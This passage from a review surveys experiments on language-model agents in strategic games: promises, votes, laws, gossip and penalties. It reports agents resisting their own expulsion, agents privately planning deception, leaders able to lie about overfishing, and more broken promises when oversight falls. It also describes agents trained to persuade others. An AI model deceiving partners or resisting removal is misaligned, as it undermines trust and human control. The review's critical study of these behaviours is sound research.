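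Lorè and Heydari (2026), in *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, used a different measure in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They averaged cooperation over all agents in each round, drew a smooth curve through the ten averages and measured how far the averages strayed from it. With neutral wording, the typical deviation for Qwen fell from 0.37 to 0.06 when agents could send messages, even though their instructions warned them to interpret the other player's statements cautiously. This measure would not detect agents that alternate out of step with one another. If half of them cooperate in odd rounds and half in even rounds, the average stays at 50%.

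To test whether the content of the messages mattered, Lorè and colleagues took the records of games with messages, replaced only the latest message in each prompt, and calculated how likely the model would be to switch. The table shows how much each replacement text reduced expected switching, in percentage points, compared with a prompt with no current message. A negative number means the replacement text made switching more likely.

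| Text in place of the latest message | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The partner's actual message | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The agent's own message, labelled as the partner's | 13.1 | 5.4 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Unrelated text | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| Unrelated text, labelled as the partner's | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |

Unrelated text without a label steadied Falcon about as much as the partner's message did, so the message's content may not have mattered. Qwen did respond to the content, since the partner's message worked much better than unrelated text with the same label. Qwen's own words worked just as well when labelled as the partner's. The message may therefore have acted as a cue, but Qwen may also have believed what its partner appeared to have said, because it could not detect the swap.

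In Granite, the latest message had almost no effect, although messages had nearly stopped the alternation over whole games. Lorè and colleagues suggest that the effect may have built up over earlier rounds, or that the agent's own words anchored its later choices. In the second case, sending a message could matter more than receiving one.

A further test paired the partner's last action with a standard message that stressed either mutual benefit or the speaker's own interests. Compared with the friendly message, the selfish one made Gemma 11.9 points more likely to switch after the partner had cooperated and 24.3 points less likely after the partner had defected. All four models responded differently to a message depending on what the partner had just done, so they were reading the words alongside the record, which they wouldn't need to do if the message were only a cue.

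Lorè and colleagues also looked for the messages' influence inside two of the models. In Qwen, they found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished friendly messages from selfish ones after the model had read them. In a small sample, removing this pattern from one late layer during play raised switching from 6% to 70%. They did not try removing a random pattern of the same kind, so part of the increase may have had nothing to do with the messages.

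### Promises in games that reward cheating

In a public goods game, a player can gain by promising to contribute and then not contributing. Madmoun and Lahlou added cheap talk to a ten-round version in which players could pay to punish each other. The contribution rate rose from 48% to 71%, but the average payoff fell from 184 tokens to 128. Each player would have ended with 200 if nobody had contributed or punished, and contributions can only raise the average, so punishment must have cost the average player at least 72 tokens with talk and at least 16 without it. Madmoun and Lahlou attribute the lower payoff to the exploitation and punishment of agents who signalled cooperation.

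Raising the multiplier from 1.6 to 4 brought the contribution rate with talk to 100%. But at that multiplier, each token in the pot returns exactly one token to the player who paid it in, so contributing costs nothing and the social dilemma disappears. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview also went from 0% to 100% in this version. These results are further evidence that talk helps when nobody has a reason to cheat.

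*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what nine models do when they have a reason to act selfishly, using six kinds of one-round game. In one, the diner's dilemma, five people split a restaurant bill equally. An expensive dish gives 10 points of enjoyment and costs 8, and a cheap one gives 5 and costs 2. If everyone orders the cheap dish, each ends with 5 − 2 = 3 points. If only one diner orders the expensive dish, the bill is 16 points and each pays a fifth of it, so that diner ends with 6.8 and the others with 1.8. If everyone orders the expensive dish, each ends with 2.

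Each prompt told the model what it had "publicly announced" and what the others had announced, then asked for its actual choice. On average, the models' choices differed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios.

On average, the models broke 56.6% of their announcements, less than the two thirds expected if announcements had no effect on their actions. The researchers wrote the announcements themselves and went through every combination, so a player whose actions didn't depend on its announcements would break them half the time in the three games with two actions and five times out of six in the three games with six. GPT-5-mini matched the expected average, breaking 66.7% of its announcements in groups of three, four and five. The lower average across all models suggests that announcements had a small effect on some of them. The effect was largest for Qwen3-30B, which broke 29.4%.

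Shi and colleagues also looked at who gained from each broken promise. In the volunteer's dilemma, for example, one player must accept a loss or everyone suffers a large one. A player who has announced that it will volunteer, and sees that another has too, can back out without harming anyone. Models broke their promises 72.9% of the time when they could gain without harming the group, and 38.4% of the time when their gain harmed the group. Models may be less willing to break a promise when doing so harms the group, but the two kinds of opportunity mostly arose in different games, which could also explain the gap.

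Another model, GPT-5.1, read the written reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises and scored how far it acknowledged the breach. For most of the models tested, most of the reasoning did not acknowledge it. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models were mostly pursuing points without reflection rather than deliberately deceiving anyone. However, the prompt asked for only brief reasoning, and the models hadn't made the promises themselves, so they may have left them unmentioned simply because they found them irrelevant.

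### How to tell a planned lie from a change of mind

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, let agents make their own promises. Groups of five played the same six kinds of game for ten rounds. In each round, an agent first wrote a private plan. The agents then made public announcements in turn, and finally each chose an action after seeing all the announcements. Comparing the three stages distinguishes different kinds of dishonesty, as these examples from the diner's dilemma show:

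| Private plan | Announcement | Action | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | Cheap | Cheap | Honest |
| Expensive | Cheap | Expensive | Planned deception |
| Cheap | Cheap | Expensive | Change of mind |
| Expensive | Cheap | Cheap | Planned to deceive, but kept the promise |

How often agents broke their promises depended heavily on the game. GPT-5.2 broke them 96.7% of the time in the diner's dilemma but 15.3% in the weakest-link game, where the lowest effort in the group determines everyone's reward. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke them in the weakest-link game but did so 61.9% of the time in the volunteer's dilemma. Llama 4 Maverick ranged from 10.2% in a fishing game to 98.6% in a game about a bar that is enjoyable only when less than half full. The paper's summary attributes a range of 0% to 98.6% to "the same model", but the 0% was Claude's and the 98.6% was Llama's. The low rates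 in the weakest-link game fit the theory, since a player there gains nothing by misleading others about its effort.

In the combinations with the most broken promises, agents had planned over 90% of the breaches privately. But in the volunteer's dilemma, GPT-5.2 had planned only 4.5% of its breaches. That makes sense if it decided to volunteer, then dropped out after hearing another agent offer. Its breach rate in that game rose from 10% in the first round to over a third by the fifth, which Shi and colleagues interpret as learning to free ride on the volunteers.

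The plans are weaker evidence of intent than they look. Each agent saw its own plan again when it wrote its announcement and when it chose its action. An agent that had written "expensive" might choose that option partly because the word was still in its prompt. The planning prompt also asked separately what the agent would do and what it would say, which could suggest that the two might differ. To test the plan's influence, researchers could hide it at the later stages, or secretly swap it for a different one and see which the agent follows. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a written plan may not reflect the computation that produces the choice.

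A broken promise also isn't necessarily selfish. In the diner's dilemma, Llama agents broke 98.4% of their promises, nearly always by announcing "expensive" and then ordering cheap. The five agents earned 2.99 points each, close to the maximum for the group. GPT agents broke almost as many promises, but they ordered expensive every round and earned 2.00 each. A listener learns almost nothing about a particular round from announcements that hardly vary, so trust in each other's words wasn't what kept the Llama agents cooperating.

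Some agents became more truthful without becoming more cooperative. When Claude and GPT shared a table, both mostly announced "cheap" in the first round but ordered expensive. By the fourth round, they announced "expensive" and ordered it. Their reported trust in one another rose from about 1.3 to 4 on a scale of 1 to 5. Their payoff stayed at 2 points because accurate announcements gave no agent a reason to order cheap.

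A lone Llama agent did badly among other models. With four GPT agents, it earned 0.82 points a round against their 2.37, and with four Claude agents it earned 0.02 against their 2.62. The diners split the bill equally, so one who orders the expensive meal always finishes the round 5 points ahead of one who orders the cheap meal. The average gaps therefore imply that Llama ordered the cheap meal in about 31% of rounds with GPT and 52% with Claude, while the others almost never did. Shi and colleagues think that Llama treated the others' announcements as commitments and adjusted to them, whereas GPT and Claude treated them as non-binding. Llama earned even less when it spoke last, presumably because it heard and believed more false promises before making its own.

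The models in these experiments treat promises differently. An experiment with five copies of one model can't reveal these differences, because the copies all misunderstand or exploit promises in the same way.

### Words, numbers and noise

If models cooperate because promises in human text usually lead to cooperation, a message without words should have less effect. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of message between pairs of agents. Some pairs wrote ordinary English, and others sent messages of ten numbers with no agreed meaning. A third group was prompted for ten random numbers without being told they were a message. In a fourth, the program inserted the random numbers itself, and a fifth had no messages. GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 each played four games as "cooperative" or "selfish" characters.

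English messages did not reliably make agents cooperate. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma between two selfish agents, Claude cooperated 2% of the time when the messages were in English and 53% when they were decimal numbers. DeepSeek cooperated 33% of the time with English and more than half the time with any kind of numbers. GPT-4o cooperated more with English than with numbers. Claude and DeepSeek may have cooperated less with English because a model told to be selfish writes selfish messages, which push its partner to defect.

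Random noise changed what some agents did. Two cooperative Mistral agents cooperated at least 85% of the time in the one-round prisoner's dilemma under most conditions, but only about 60% of the time when the program inserted random numbers. In ten-round games, Claude cooperated more in the last round with any kind of message, including the inserted noise, than with none. Researchers who compared only talk with silence would count this increase as an effect of communication.

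The numbers that agents wrote themselves were far from random. When GPT-4o had to send decimal numbers in the Harmony game, 65% of them were 5, the payoff to each player when both cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, about 82% were 0 or 1, which are also payoffs in that game. All four models reused a few such numbers, and usually did so more as games went on. Agents may have sent 5 to propose the outcome worth 5 to each player, or they may have just repeated numbers from the prompt, which would produce much the same messages.

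Buscemi and colleagues therefore checked whether agents' actions varied with the most common number in the message they received. In one-round games, they found a statistically significant link in 21 of 60 combinations of model, game and characters when agents sent numbers as messages, compared with about 3 expected by chance. They found no such link in 53 combinations when the program inserted noise, but found one in 23 of 57 when agents produced numbers without being told to communicate.

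Agents' actions were linked to one another's numbers, but intending to communicate did not change how often this happened. The link may not always reflect a response to the message. The second agent wrote its numbers after seeing the first agent's. If the first agent's numbers reflected what it was already going to do, and the second agent echoed them, the first agent's action would match the message it received even if it ignored that message. Testing only the second agent's actions, or having both agents write at the same time, would remove this problem.

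The experiment is similar to the "swordfish" test described earlier, in which players use an arbitrary word to mean "I will cooperate", except that nobody told these agents what the numbers meant. Giving one number an agreed meaning, such as "7 means I will cooperate", would show whether agents can use an arbitrary signal as a promise.

### Messages that cost something or can be checked

All of these messages were free, and the only check on them was the record of what the speaker did next. There is little evidence on what happens when agents must pay to send a message, or when recipients can have it verified before acting on it. Both papers by Shi and colleagues leave penalties for agents that break their announcements to future work. El Mir and colleagues point out that common software for connecting agents relies on messages that are not verified in this way.

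Aumann's stag hunt, with Artemis and Calliope, would suit an experiment on this, because there a liar does gain something. Suppose Calliope will hunt the stag only if Artemis convinces her, and that both will otherwise hunt rabbits for 7 points each. Being believed is worth 2 points to an Artemis who really will hunt the stag (9 instead of 7), but only 1 point to an Artemis who plans to hunt rabbits (8 instead of 7). A fee for sending the message "stag" should therefore have these effects on players who care about points:

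| Fee | Honest Artemis, if believed | Lying Artemis, if believed | What Calliope learns from a paid message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.5, so she pays | 7.5, so she pays | Nothing |
| 1.5 | 7.5, so she pays | 6.5, so she stays silent | Artemis will hunt the stag |
| 2.5 | 6.5, so she stays silent | 5.5, so she stays silent | Nobody sends one |

Agents that use messages as costly signals should trust a message with a fee of 1.5 more than one with a fee of 0.5, and should stop sending messages when the fee is 2.5. Agents that respond to a cue should trust messages at all three fees about equally, or perhaps respond to the most expensive one because paying sounds sincere. Multiplying all the payoffs and fees by ten should not change how the first kind of agent behaves. A second version could take the fee from a reserve that an agent needs to stay in the game, as in the experiment by Downes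 and colleagues. This would test whether a lasting consequence makes a payment more believable than a stated payoff does.

To test checkable messages, the program could ask Artemis to choose her action first, then tell Calliope whether Artemis's message matched it, marking the message "verified" if it did. In a control version, the program would attach the word "verified" to messages at random and tell Calliope that it does so. An agent that understands the check should rely on the word in the first version and ignore it in the second. If the word raises cooperation equally in both, the agent is responding to the word itself rather than to the check.

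## Experiments with votes, elections and agreed rules

A group that talks can also decide something, such as a catch limit, a law or a leader. The program may then simply show everyone the result, give an elected leader the power to impose fines, or apply the agreed rule automatically. In the experiment by Kroll and colleagues, students who held a non-binding vote contributed little more than students who didn't vote. Experiments with agents cover most of the range from announcement to enforcement, but few isolate the effect of the vote.

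### Adding one institution at a time

Seyedin and colleagues started with five agents playing a public goods game in silence for 20 rounds, then added messages, a manager, elections and a salary. They count an agent as cooperating in any round where it contributes anything, so one token counts as much as 20. The table shows this cooperation rate for groups of identical models without a manager, with the average contribution out of 20 tokens in brackets.

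| Model | No messages | Private messages | Public messages | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% (10.0) | 100% (16.6) | 100% (20.0) | 100% (19.9) |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% (10.0) | 100% (10.0) | 100% (12.4) | 100% (10.0) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97% (9.7) | 98% (13.5) | 100% (15.1) | 100% (15.1) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.5% (5.6) | 31.5% (3.3) | 99.5% (15.0) | 93% (18.5) |
| Grok 3 | 4.5% (0.4) | 77.5% (12.2) | 95% (19.0) | 95% (19.0) |
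| Qwen Plus | 0% (0.0) | 15.5% (1.2) | 55.5% (5.3) | 62% (5.7) |
| Average | 59% (5.9) | 70% (9.5) | 92% (14.5) | 92% (14.7) |

When agents could send public messages, Grok went from free riding to contributing nearly all its tokens. Claude agents already counted as cooperators without messages but gave only half their tokens, and public messages doubled that amount. Qwen also cooperated much more often with public messages, but it remained the least cooperative model and broke about a third of its public promises.

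Private messages alone helped less. Seyedin and colleagues conclude that they can be worse than silence, because Gemini's cooperation fell from 55.5% in silence to 31.5% with private messages. But in a second run of the silent version, Gemini cooperated 96% of the time and DeepSeek 64%. Gemini's two silent runs therefore differed by more than the supposed effect of private messages. The study ran two to five games per set-up and gives no margins of error, so only very large differences, such as Grok's, deserve much weight.

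The researchers then mixed the models, leaving out one of the six each time. When the agents could talk but had no manager, the group without Qwen cooperated 99.5% of the time and the groups with Qwen between 80.5% and 90%. Seyedin and colleagues conclude that cooperative agents can keep one defector in check but not two. Four Claude agents did keep a lone Qwen cooperating, which fits this conclusion. However, in the mix without Grok, Qwen was also the only model that usually defected, and the group cooperated just 85.5% of the time, so the result may depend on which models the other four agents are.

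Seyedin and colleagues next added a manager, who can fine players as described earlier and also spend up to ten tokens a round on rewards, each worth three tokens to the recipient. (In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, by contrast, each agent decides every round whether to join a group with sanctions.) They report that a manager raised Grok's cooperation from 16% to 100% and Qwen's from 0% to between 56% and 76%. But in this comparison, only the groups with a manager could talk. Grok had already reached 95% and Qwen 62% with talk and no manager. Talk therefore explains most of the improvement they attribute to enforcement.

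### What elections added

In some of these groups, the agents elected the manager every five rounds. The current manager defended its record, the candidates gave speeches and could send private offers to voters, and the candidate with the most votes won. The vote was binding because the program gave the winner the power to fine and reward. For comparison, other groups had a permanent manager or rotated the job.

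Elections made no visible difference to earnings. Averaged over the six models, each agent gained about 302 tokens under a permanent manager, 299 under a rotating one and 295 under an elected one. Groups of identical models kept the same manager in all 27 elections, and mixed groups changed managers in only 4 of 48. Random voting among five candidates would have replaced the manager about four times in five, so agents clearly favoured the one in office. Votes were still spread over several candidates, and the manager won with the largest share. In a group of identical models, keeping the manager isn't obviously a mistake, since every challenger is a copy of the same model.

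When the manager was paid five extra tokens a round, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok began to campaign with private messages that the researchers classify as deals, mainly favours in return for votes. Claude and Qwen had already sent such messages without a salary, and GPT-4o never did. The researchers haven't checked the classification against human judgement, and some of their printed examples only propose that two players match each other's contributions. When the job instead cost the manager tokens, a cost of five had much the same effect as a cost of three. This is consistent with a model reacting more to whether a job pays than to how much, but the two amounts are too close for a strong test.

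Seyedin and colleagues also reduced oversight by hiding who had imposed a fine. Broken promises then rose from 0% to 2.0% for Claude, 2.4% for GPT-4o and 4.3% for Grok, while Qwen's rate stayed above 21%. The manager still saw every contribution, so the risk of being caught hadn't changed, and the increases are small for so few games. Both points weaken the researchers' interpretation that the models became less honest because nobody was watching. Telling agents that the other players were real people made no difference to five of the six models, but those five already cooperated at least 96% of the time, which left little room for an effect.

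### A voted rule that nobody has to follow

*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) tests a rule that the program announces but never applies. The agents are villagers who fish in a shared lake. The prompt specifies how much fish they must eat each day and that they die if their balance falls below zero, but not how effort turns into fish or how quickly the lake recovers. Gupta and colleagues left this out so that the villagers would have to learn it from experience, because a model given an explicit reward formula may just repeat a strategy it learned in training.

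One round goes like this:

1. Each villager reads its own strategy, written in a sentence or so, and the village's shared policy. It also sees how much effort others made and how well they did. It then chooses an effort between 0 and 1. The more effort it makes and the fuller the lake, the more it catches, and the program subtracts the day's food.
2. Each villager may name another to punish, and the program reduces that villager's balance.
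3. Each villager revises its own strategy and proposes a policy for the village. It may imitate villagers who have done well, which Gupta and colleagues call social learning.
4. The villagers vote on the proposals. The program copies the winning text into everyone's prompts for the next round.

The fish stock then regrows. A lake that can hold 300 fish and has 150 left gains 45 in the fast-growth version and 15 in the harsh version. The game ends when the stock collapses, the first villager starves, or 50 rounds have passed.

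The winning policy could contain anything. DeepSeek-R1 proposed early on that everyone fish with full effort, and by the tenth round the proposed effort was down to 0.6. By the fortieth, DeepSeek-R1 proposed that villagers pay part of their balance into a common fund, although the game had no action for this.

To find out what kept the villages going, Gupta and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B without social learning, without the voted policy, and without either. The figure below for the complete version is calculated from the other three figures and the overall average.

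| What the villagers had | Average rounds before the game ended |
|---|---|
| Neither | 16.2 |
| Social learning only | 17.6 |
| Voted policy only | 27.1 |
| Both | about 23 |

Villages collapsed soonest with neither the voted policy nor social learning, but the voted policy accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Social learning added little alone and may have done harm when combined with the vote. Gupta and colleagues suggest that villagers who can see one another's results may copy whoever has the largest catch today, which empties the lake. Villages that started with selfish strategies lasted 38.2 rounds on average with only the voted policy. The policy's benefit depended on the model. With only the voted policy, GPT-4o villages lasted 16.7 rounds and the others 32.3.

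The vote was not binding, and a control version had no vote. A non-binding vote therefore seems to have helped these agents more than it helped the students in Kroll and colleagues' experiment. But villagers could punish one another in every version, and a shared policy may have helped them agree on whom to punish. No version had the program supply a policy that nobody had voted for, so repeating a sensible sentence in every prompt might have worked just as well.

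### Electing a leader with a plan

*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that choose a policy by electing a leader. It uses the fishing lake of Piatti and colleagues, except that the remaining fish multiply by a random factor between 1 and 3 instead of always doubling. Before each harvest, four candidates each write a plan. Their prompts give them different personalities, from altruistic to competitive, while the voters are neutral. The plan with the most votes goes into every agent's prompt, and each agent then privately chooses its catch.

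The vote is binding on who leads. Only the leader sees what everyone caught. It then reports to the group and opens the discussion, and it may lie to hide its own overfishing. But it can't limit anyone's catch, so the winning plan is a symbolic rule.

Elected leadership increased the total catch by 55.4% and survival time by 128.6% across several strong models. The study included controls with no leader and with a permanent, unelected leader. Voters most often chose candidates that had been prompted to value the group's reward.

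That preference makes the effect of the election hard to isolate. Unlike a leaderless group, a group with an elected leader has a written plan, usually has a public-spirited leader, and has voted. Any of these could explain the improvement. The leaderless groups also consisted entirely of neutral voters, while the others included four agents with special personalities. A group with a permanent leader who has the same personality as the usual winner is a better comparison. An even better test would be to hold an election and then decide at random whether to install the winner or an unelected candidate with the same personality and plan, much as Dal Bó and colleagues sometimes overrode their human voters.

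### Laws that the program runs

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) lets agents write laws as short computer programs. Five agents fish in a lake for up to 12 rounds, and each needs 7 units of fish a round to stay in the game. After each harvest, they discuss what to do, and any agent may propose a law that caps catches, moves savings between agents, or expels someone. The software tests the law on a copy of the game and shows voters a summary and the law's immediate effects. If a majority approves, the law runs in every later round until the agents repeal it.

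Rehm compared these groups with groups that could talk but not pass laws. Eight models each played five games per condition. The table shows how often a group lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving. An agent expelled by the others didn't count as starved.

| Lake | Talk only | Talk and laws |
|---|---|---|
| Enough fish for all five | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Just enough if the group saves early on | 5.0% | 5.0% |
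| Too few fish for all five | 0.0% | 2.5% |

The improvement in the first row could be due to chance. If laws made no difference, a gap this large would appear about 3.5% of the time, but Rehm ran six such tests, and correcting for that raises the figure to 21%. Much of the gain came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which overfished in every round and never survived without laws, but succeeded in four of its five games with them. GPT-5.4 Mini always succeeded with or without laws, and Mistral Small 4 did worse with them.

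In the harshest lake, the sustainable catch eventually falls to 28 units, enough for only four agents. A group without savings must therefore expel someone or let someone starve. Agents often proposed expulsions but rarely passed them. Rehm also tried a version with no vote, in which one agent could enact any valid law by itself. Groups in this version succeeded in 15.0% of games, compared with 2.5% for groups that voted. The difference could be chance, but majority approval clearly didn't help groups survive. Rehm tried this version only in the harshest lake, so nobody knows whether the vote mattered in lakes where laws seemed to help.

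### Announcing a rule and applying it

Suppose five agents agree on a limit of 10 units and one takes 40. In Gupta and colleagues' village, the agreement gives the others a reason to punish the offender, if they notice and choose to act. In Faulkner and colleagues' lake, the leader can expose the offender or cover for it. In Rehm's game, the program confiscates the extra 30 units by default. It does so every round, whether or not the agents remember the law or still agree with it.

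The published comparisons can't show whether laws enforced by the program have the large advantage one might expect, because the studies differ in their models, lakes and ways of counting success. Rehm's control groups had no laws, so the improvement in the plentiful lake could come from the program's enforcement or from agents agreeing on a number and sticking to it. A direct test would let every group vote on laws but have the program enforce them in only half of the games. It would also need to vary what the agents believe, for example by telling some groups that the program will enforce a law when it won't. Agents that respond to the announcement would keep to the limit in those groups too, at least until an agent broke it and kept the fish.

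### A vote that decides the whole team's move

*You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a vote to make a team act as one player. In the Red-Black Game, two teams of five play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, where black means cooperation and red means defection. Each team gains 3 points if both choose black and loses 3 if both choose red. If they differ, the red team gains 6 and the black team loses 6. Three rounds multiply these points by three, five and ten respectively.

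Before each choice, the members of a team take turns giving a recommendation and their reasons, which the whole team reads. They then vote at the same time, and the program plays the majority's colour. The vote is binding, so nobody can free ride within the team, but the dilemma between the two teams remains.

The researchers gave special training to only one kind of agent, which they call a seed agent. They had a larger model, Kimi-K2, write persuasive arguments for cooperation, then trained Qwen3-14B on a selection of them. The seed agent's teammates were ordinary Qwen3-14B agents. In other teams, Kimi-K2 or Gemini 3.1 Pro took the seed agent's place with only a prompt and no extra training.

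In scenarios that the seed hadn't trained on, ordinary teams chose black 24.8% of the time, teams with one seed 62.2%, and teams of five seeds 95.6%. One seed was more effective than Kimi-K2, even when Kimi-K2's prompt told it to cooperate, but less effective than Gemini with such a prompt. As a control, Hsing and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen3-14B on general reasoning problems. One such agent raised cooperation to 41%, so part of the seed's effect may come from chance or from having a different kind of teammate.

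They credit the seed's arguments for the rest. In a further test, the seeds could state their vote but give no reasons, and cooperation in teams with one seed fell from 62% to 38%. But teams with four of these silenced seeds chose black only 50% of the time. Four seeds can win any vote in a team of five, so the seeds themselves must often have voted red. Taking away their arguments changed their own votes, perhaps because a seed needs to write the case for cooperation before it will vote for it. The test therefore can't show how much those arguments had persuaded the other agents.

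It is also unclear what cooperation achieved in this game. According to the appendix, the opposing team in the main experiments always chose red. Against such a team, black loses 6 points and red loses only 3, so the seed was persuading its team to accept a larger loss. (Some of the reported scores are too high for an opponent that always defects, so the opponent may have varied.)

Every version of the Red-Black Game that Hsing and colleagues ran included a vote. In a separate public goods game without a vote, ordinary agents contributed about a quarter more when the group included four seeds than when it included none. Seeds can therefore have some influence without a vote, but the two games are too different to show what voting added.

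### Deliberation or conformity

When agents vote almost unanimously after a discussion, the reasons they heard may have persuaded them, they may have followed the crowd, or they may have agreed from the start. If each of five copies of a model has a 98% chance of voting yes before the discussion, all five will vote yes about 90% of the time even if they ignore what the others say. Following the crowd can also produce full agreement on its own, as De Marzo and colleagues found with opinions that had no meaning and no reasons behind them.

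A unanimous vote is therefore weak evidence of how the group reached it, and changes of mind are better evidence. In Red-Black teams with one seed, Hsing and colleagues counted 61 shifts towards cooperation and 28 away from it among ordinary teammates after they heard the seed. Majority-following can't easily explain why teammates would move towards a lone dissenter, though the rest may have followed once one or two had moved. The argument didn't have to be a good one, since a seed trained to argue for defection reduced cooperation among Llama agents from 62% to 13%.

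Rehm's agents passed only 531 of 2,171 proposals. They passed 35% of catch limits but under 2% of expulsions whose preview named the target. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for its own proposals 85% of the time when the preview showed that another agent would be removed, and 3% of the time when it showed that Qwen would be. This looks like self-interest, but a sentence in the prompt could override it. In a test with the harshest conditions, agents accepted their own removal 91% of the time after a reminder of their duty to the community and 2.5% of the time after an instruction to pursue their own interest.

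How the ballot presented a law mattered almost as much. Rehm had agents vote, without prior discussion, on two versions of the same expulsion law. When the law would take effect at once and the preview named the agent to be expelled, 8% of votes were in favour. When it would take effect only in a later crisis, and the preview therefore showed nobody leaving, 55% were. Agents had a sensible reason to mind the delayed expulsion less, since it might never happen, but support fell to 33% when the ballot also stated, truthfully, which agent the delayed law would remove. Most voters had understood the law without that line, since two thirds of those who saw the delayed version without it mentioned the removal in their explanations.

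These voters had no group to follow, so conformity can't explain the difference. An experiment on deliberation would need to record each agent's vote before and after discussion, and vary the quality of the arguments separately from the number of agents who support them. If one sound argument changed more votes than three agents repeating a bad one, the content of the discussion would be influencing the votes.

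## Experiments with disapproval, reputation and penalties

After a member cheats, the others in the group can also complain, warn the cheater's next partner, pay to take away some of the cheater's points, or have the program undo the action. People in laboratory experiments responded to disapproval alone for a while and to fines for longer. For agents, it matters a great deal whether the reaction changes what the cheater can do or only what it reads.

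### How gossip reaches the next partner

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes ALIGN, a system in which agents gossip about one another. Its simplest test is a donation game. Each round, the program pairs the agents at random, and one agent in each pair, the donor, can give up 1 point so that the other receives 5. Donors then become recipients, and everyone gets a new partner. No pair meets twice, so a recipient can never return the favor to its donor. A donor gains from giving only if it persuades someone else to be generous to it later, which is called indirect reciprocity.

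A judgement influences a later partner in four steps:

1. The recipient sees what the donor did, picks one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism) and writes a message in its own words.
2. The program adds the message to a public log.
3. When another agent has to decide whether to give to that donor, its prompt contains the log and its own memories.
4. It writes a short reflection, then gives or refuses.

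The judgement itself takes no points from anyone, but its target loses 5 points if a later donor reads it and refuses to give.

For a player who wants points, giving can pay only if the game has no known end and future points count for enough. The experiment sets a discount factor, a number by which points lose value with each round of delay. A donor pays 1 point now and hopes to receive 5 in the next round, which are worth 5 times the discount factor today. Giving is therefore worthwhile if the factor is above 0.2 and other agents refuse to help those with a bad name. The table shows how often seven of the eight models gave:

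| Model | No gossip, factor 0.99 | Gossip, 0.99 | Gossip, 0.5 | Gossip, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 97% | 1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 36% | 4% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% | 65% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, no reasoning | 0% | 94% | 90% | 27% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 62% | 50% |

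Gossip helped every model. The first two also stopped giving when the factor fell below 0.2, as a player who wanted points would. Like the similarity experiment by Kundu and colleagues, this is evidence that stated payoffs can act as incentives for some models. GPT-4o mini gave whether or not giving would earn it points, so the friendly messages may have worked as a cue for that model.

However, the agents' prompts could include an explanation of the game's equilibrium, and some of their reflections use the technical term for it. Zhu and colleagues found that this explanation helped some weaker models but was not the main cause of cooperation. The games were also short. Agents that always gave made only four donations each, so games without a stated end lasted about eight rounds.

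In another version, witnesses could send only a 0 or a 1. Cooperation dropped sharply when nobody had told the agents what the digits meant. Even when 1 had an agreed positive meaning and 0 a negative one, several models cooperated less than they did with full sentences. This resembles the "swordfish" test. A player who reasons from the points should understand a digit well enough to act on it. But a sentence can also explain why the witness disapproved, so the drop doesn't prove that the models were imitating human text.

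Agents could also cope with some false gossip. Zhu and colleagues added two attackers that gave nothing, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the attackers, because they could compare the gossip with their own experience.

### Returning the fish

Gossip works slowly, since a cheat loses nothing until he meets someone who has heard about him, and a fish stock may not last that long. In the fishery in *Restitution Over Deterrence* (2026), a single greedy agent wiped out the stock within two to three rounds, despite social pressure from the others. When a majority vote could immediately return that agent's catch to the water, the outcome improved by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four families of models. Expelling the agent or returning the catch after a delay worked less well.

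The title credits restitution rather than deterrence, and restitution can save the stock even if the outsider learns nothing. In Piatti and colleagues' simulation, a lake holds up to 100 tons of fish, and the stock doubles each month up to that limit. Suppose four fishers catch 10 tons each and an outsider takes the other 60, leaving the lake empty. If the group returns the 60 tons before the fish breed, they grow back to the 100-ton limit. The outsider can take 60 tons every month, and the lake will recover each time the group returns them.

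Expelling the outsider leaves the lake just as empty, because he takes the 60 tons with him. If he returns them a month late, no fish breed in the meantime, and a stock below 5 tons never recovers in this lake. Immediate restitution should therefore beat both alternatives on arithmetic alone.

Two further versions could separate the effect of deterrence from that of restocking. In one, the program would destroy the confiscated catch, so that the outsider lost as much as before but the lake gained nothing. In the other, the outsider would keep its catch while the program restocked the lake. If the outsider took less in the first version than when it faced no penalty, the loss would be deterring it. An outsider with firm instructions to be greedy would probably ignore the loss, so its behavior would be weak evidence of how ordinary agents respond to penalties.

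Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did partly restrain the outsider with social pressure, through conversation alone. *Restitution Over Deterrence* concludes that formal enforcement works because it doesn't depend on responsiveness to social pressure. It still requires a majority willing to vote for it.

### Choosing whether to live under sanctions

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, seven agents play a public goods game for 15 rounds. At the start of each round, they choose between a group that allows sanctions and one that doesn't. Both groups multiply their members' contributions by 1.6 and share the result equally. Members of the group with sanctions can then spend tokens to reward or punish each other. A reward costs 1 token and gives the recipient 1, while a punishment costs 1 and takes away 3.

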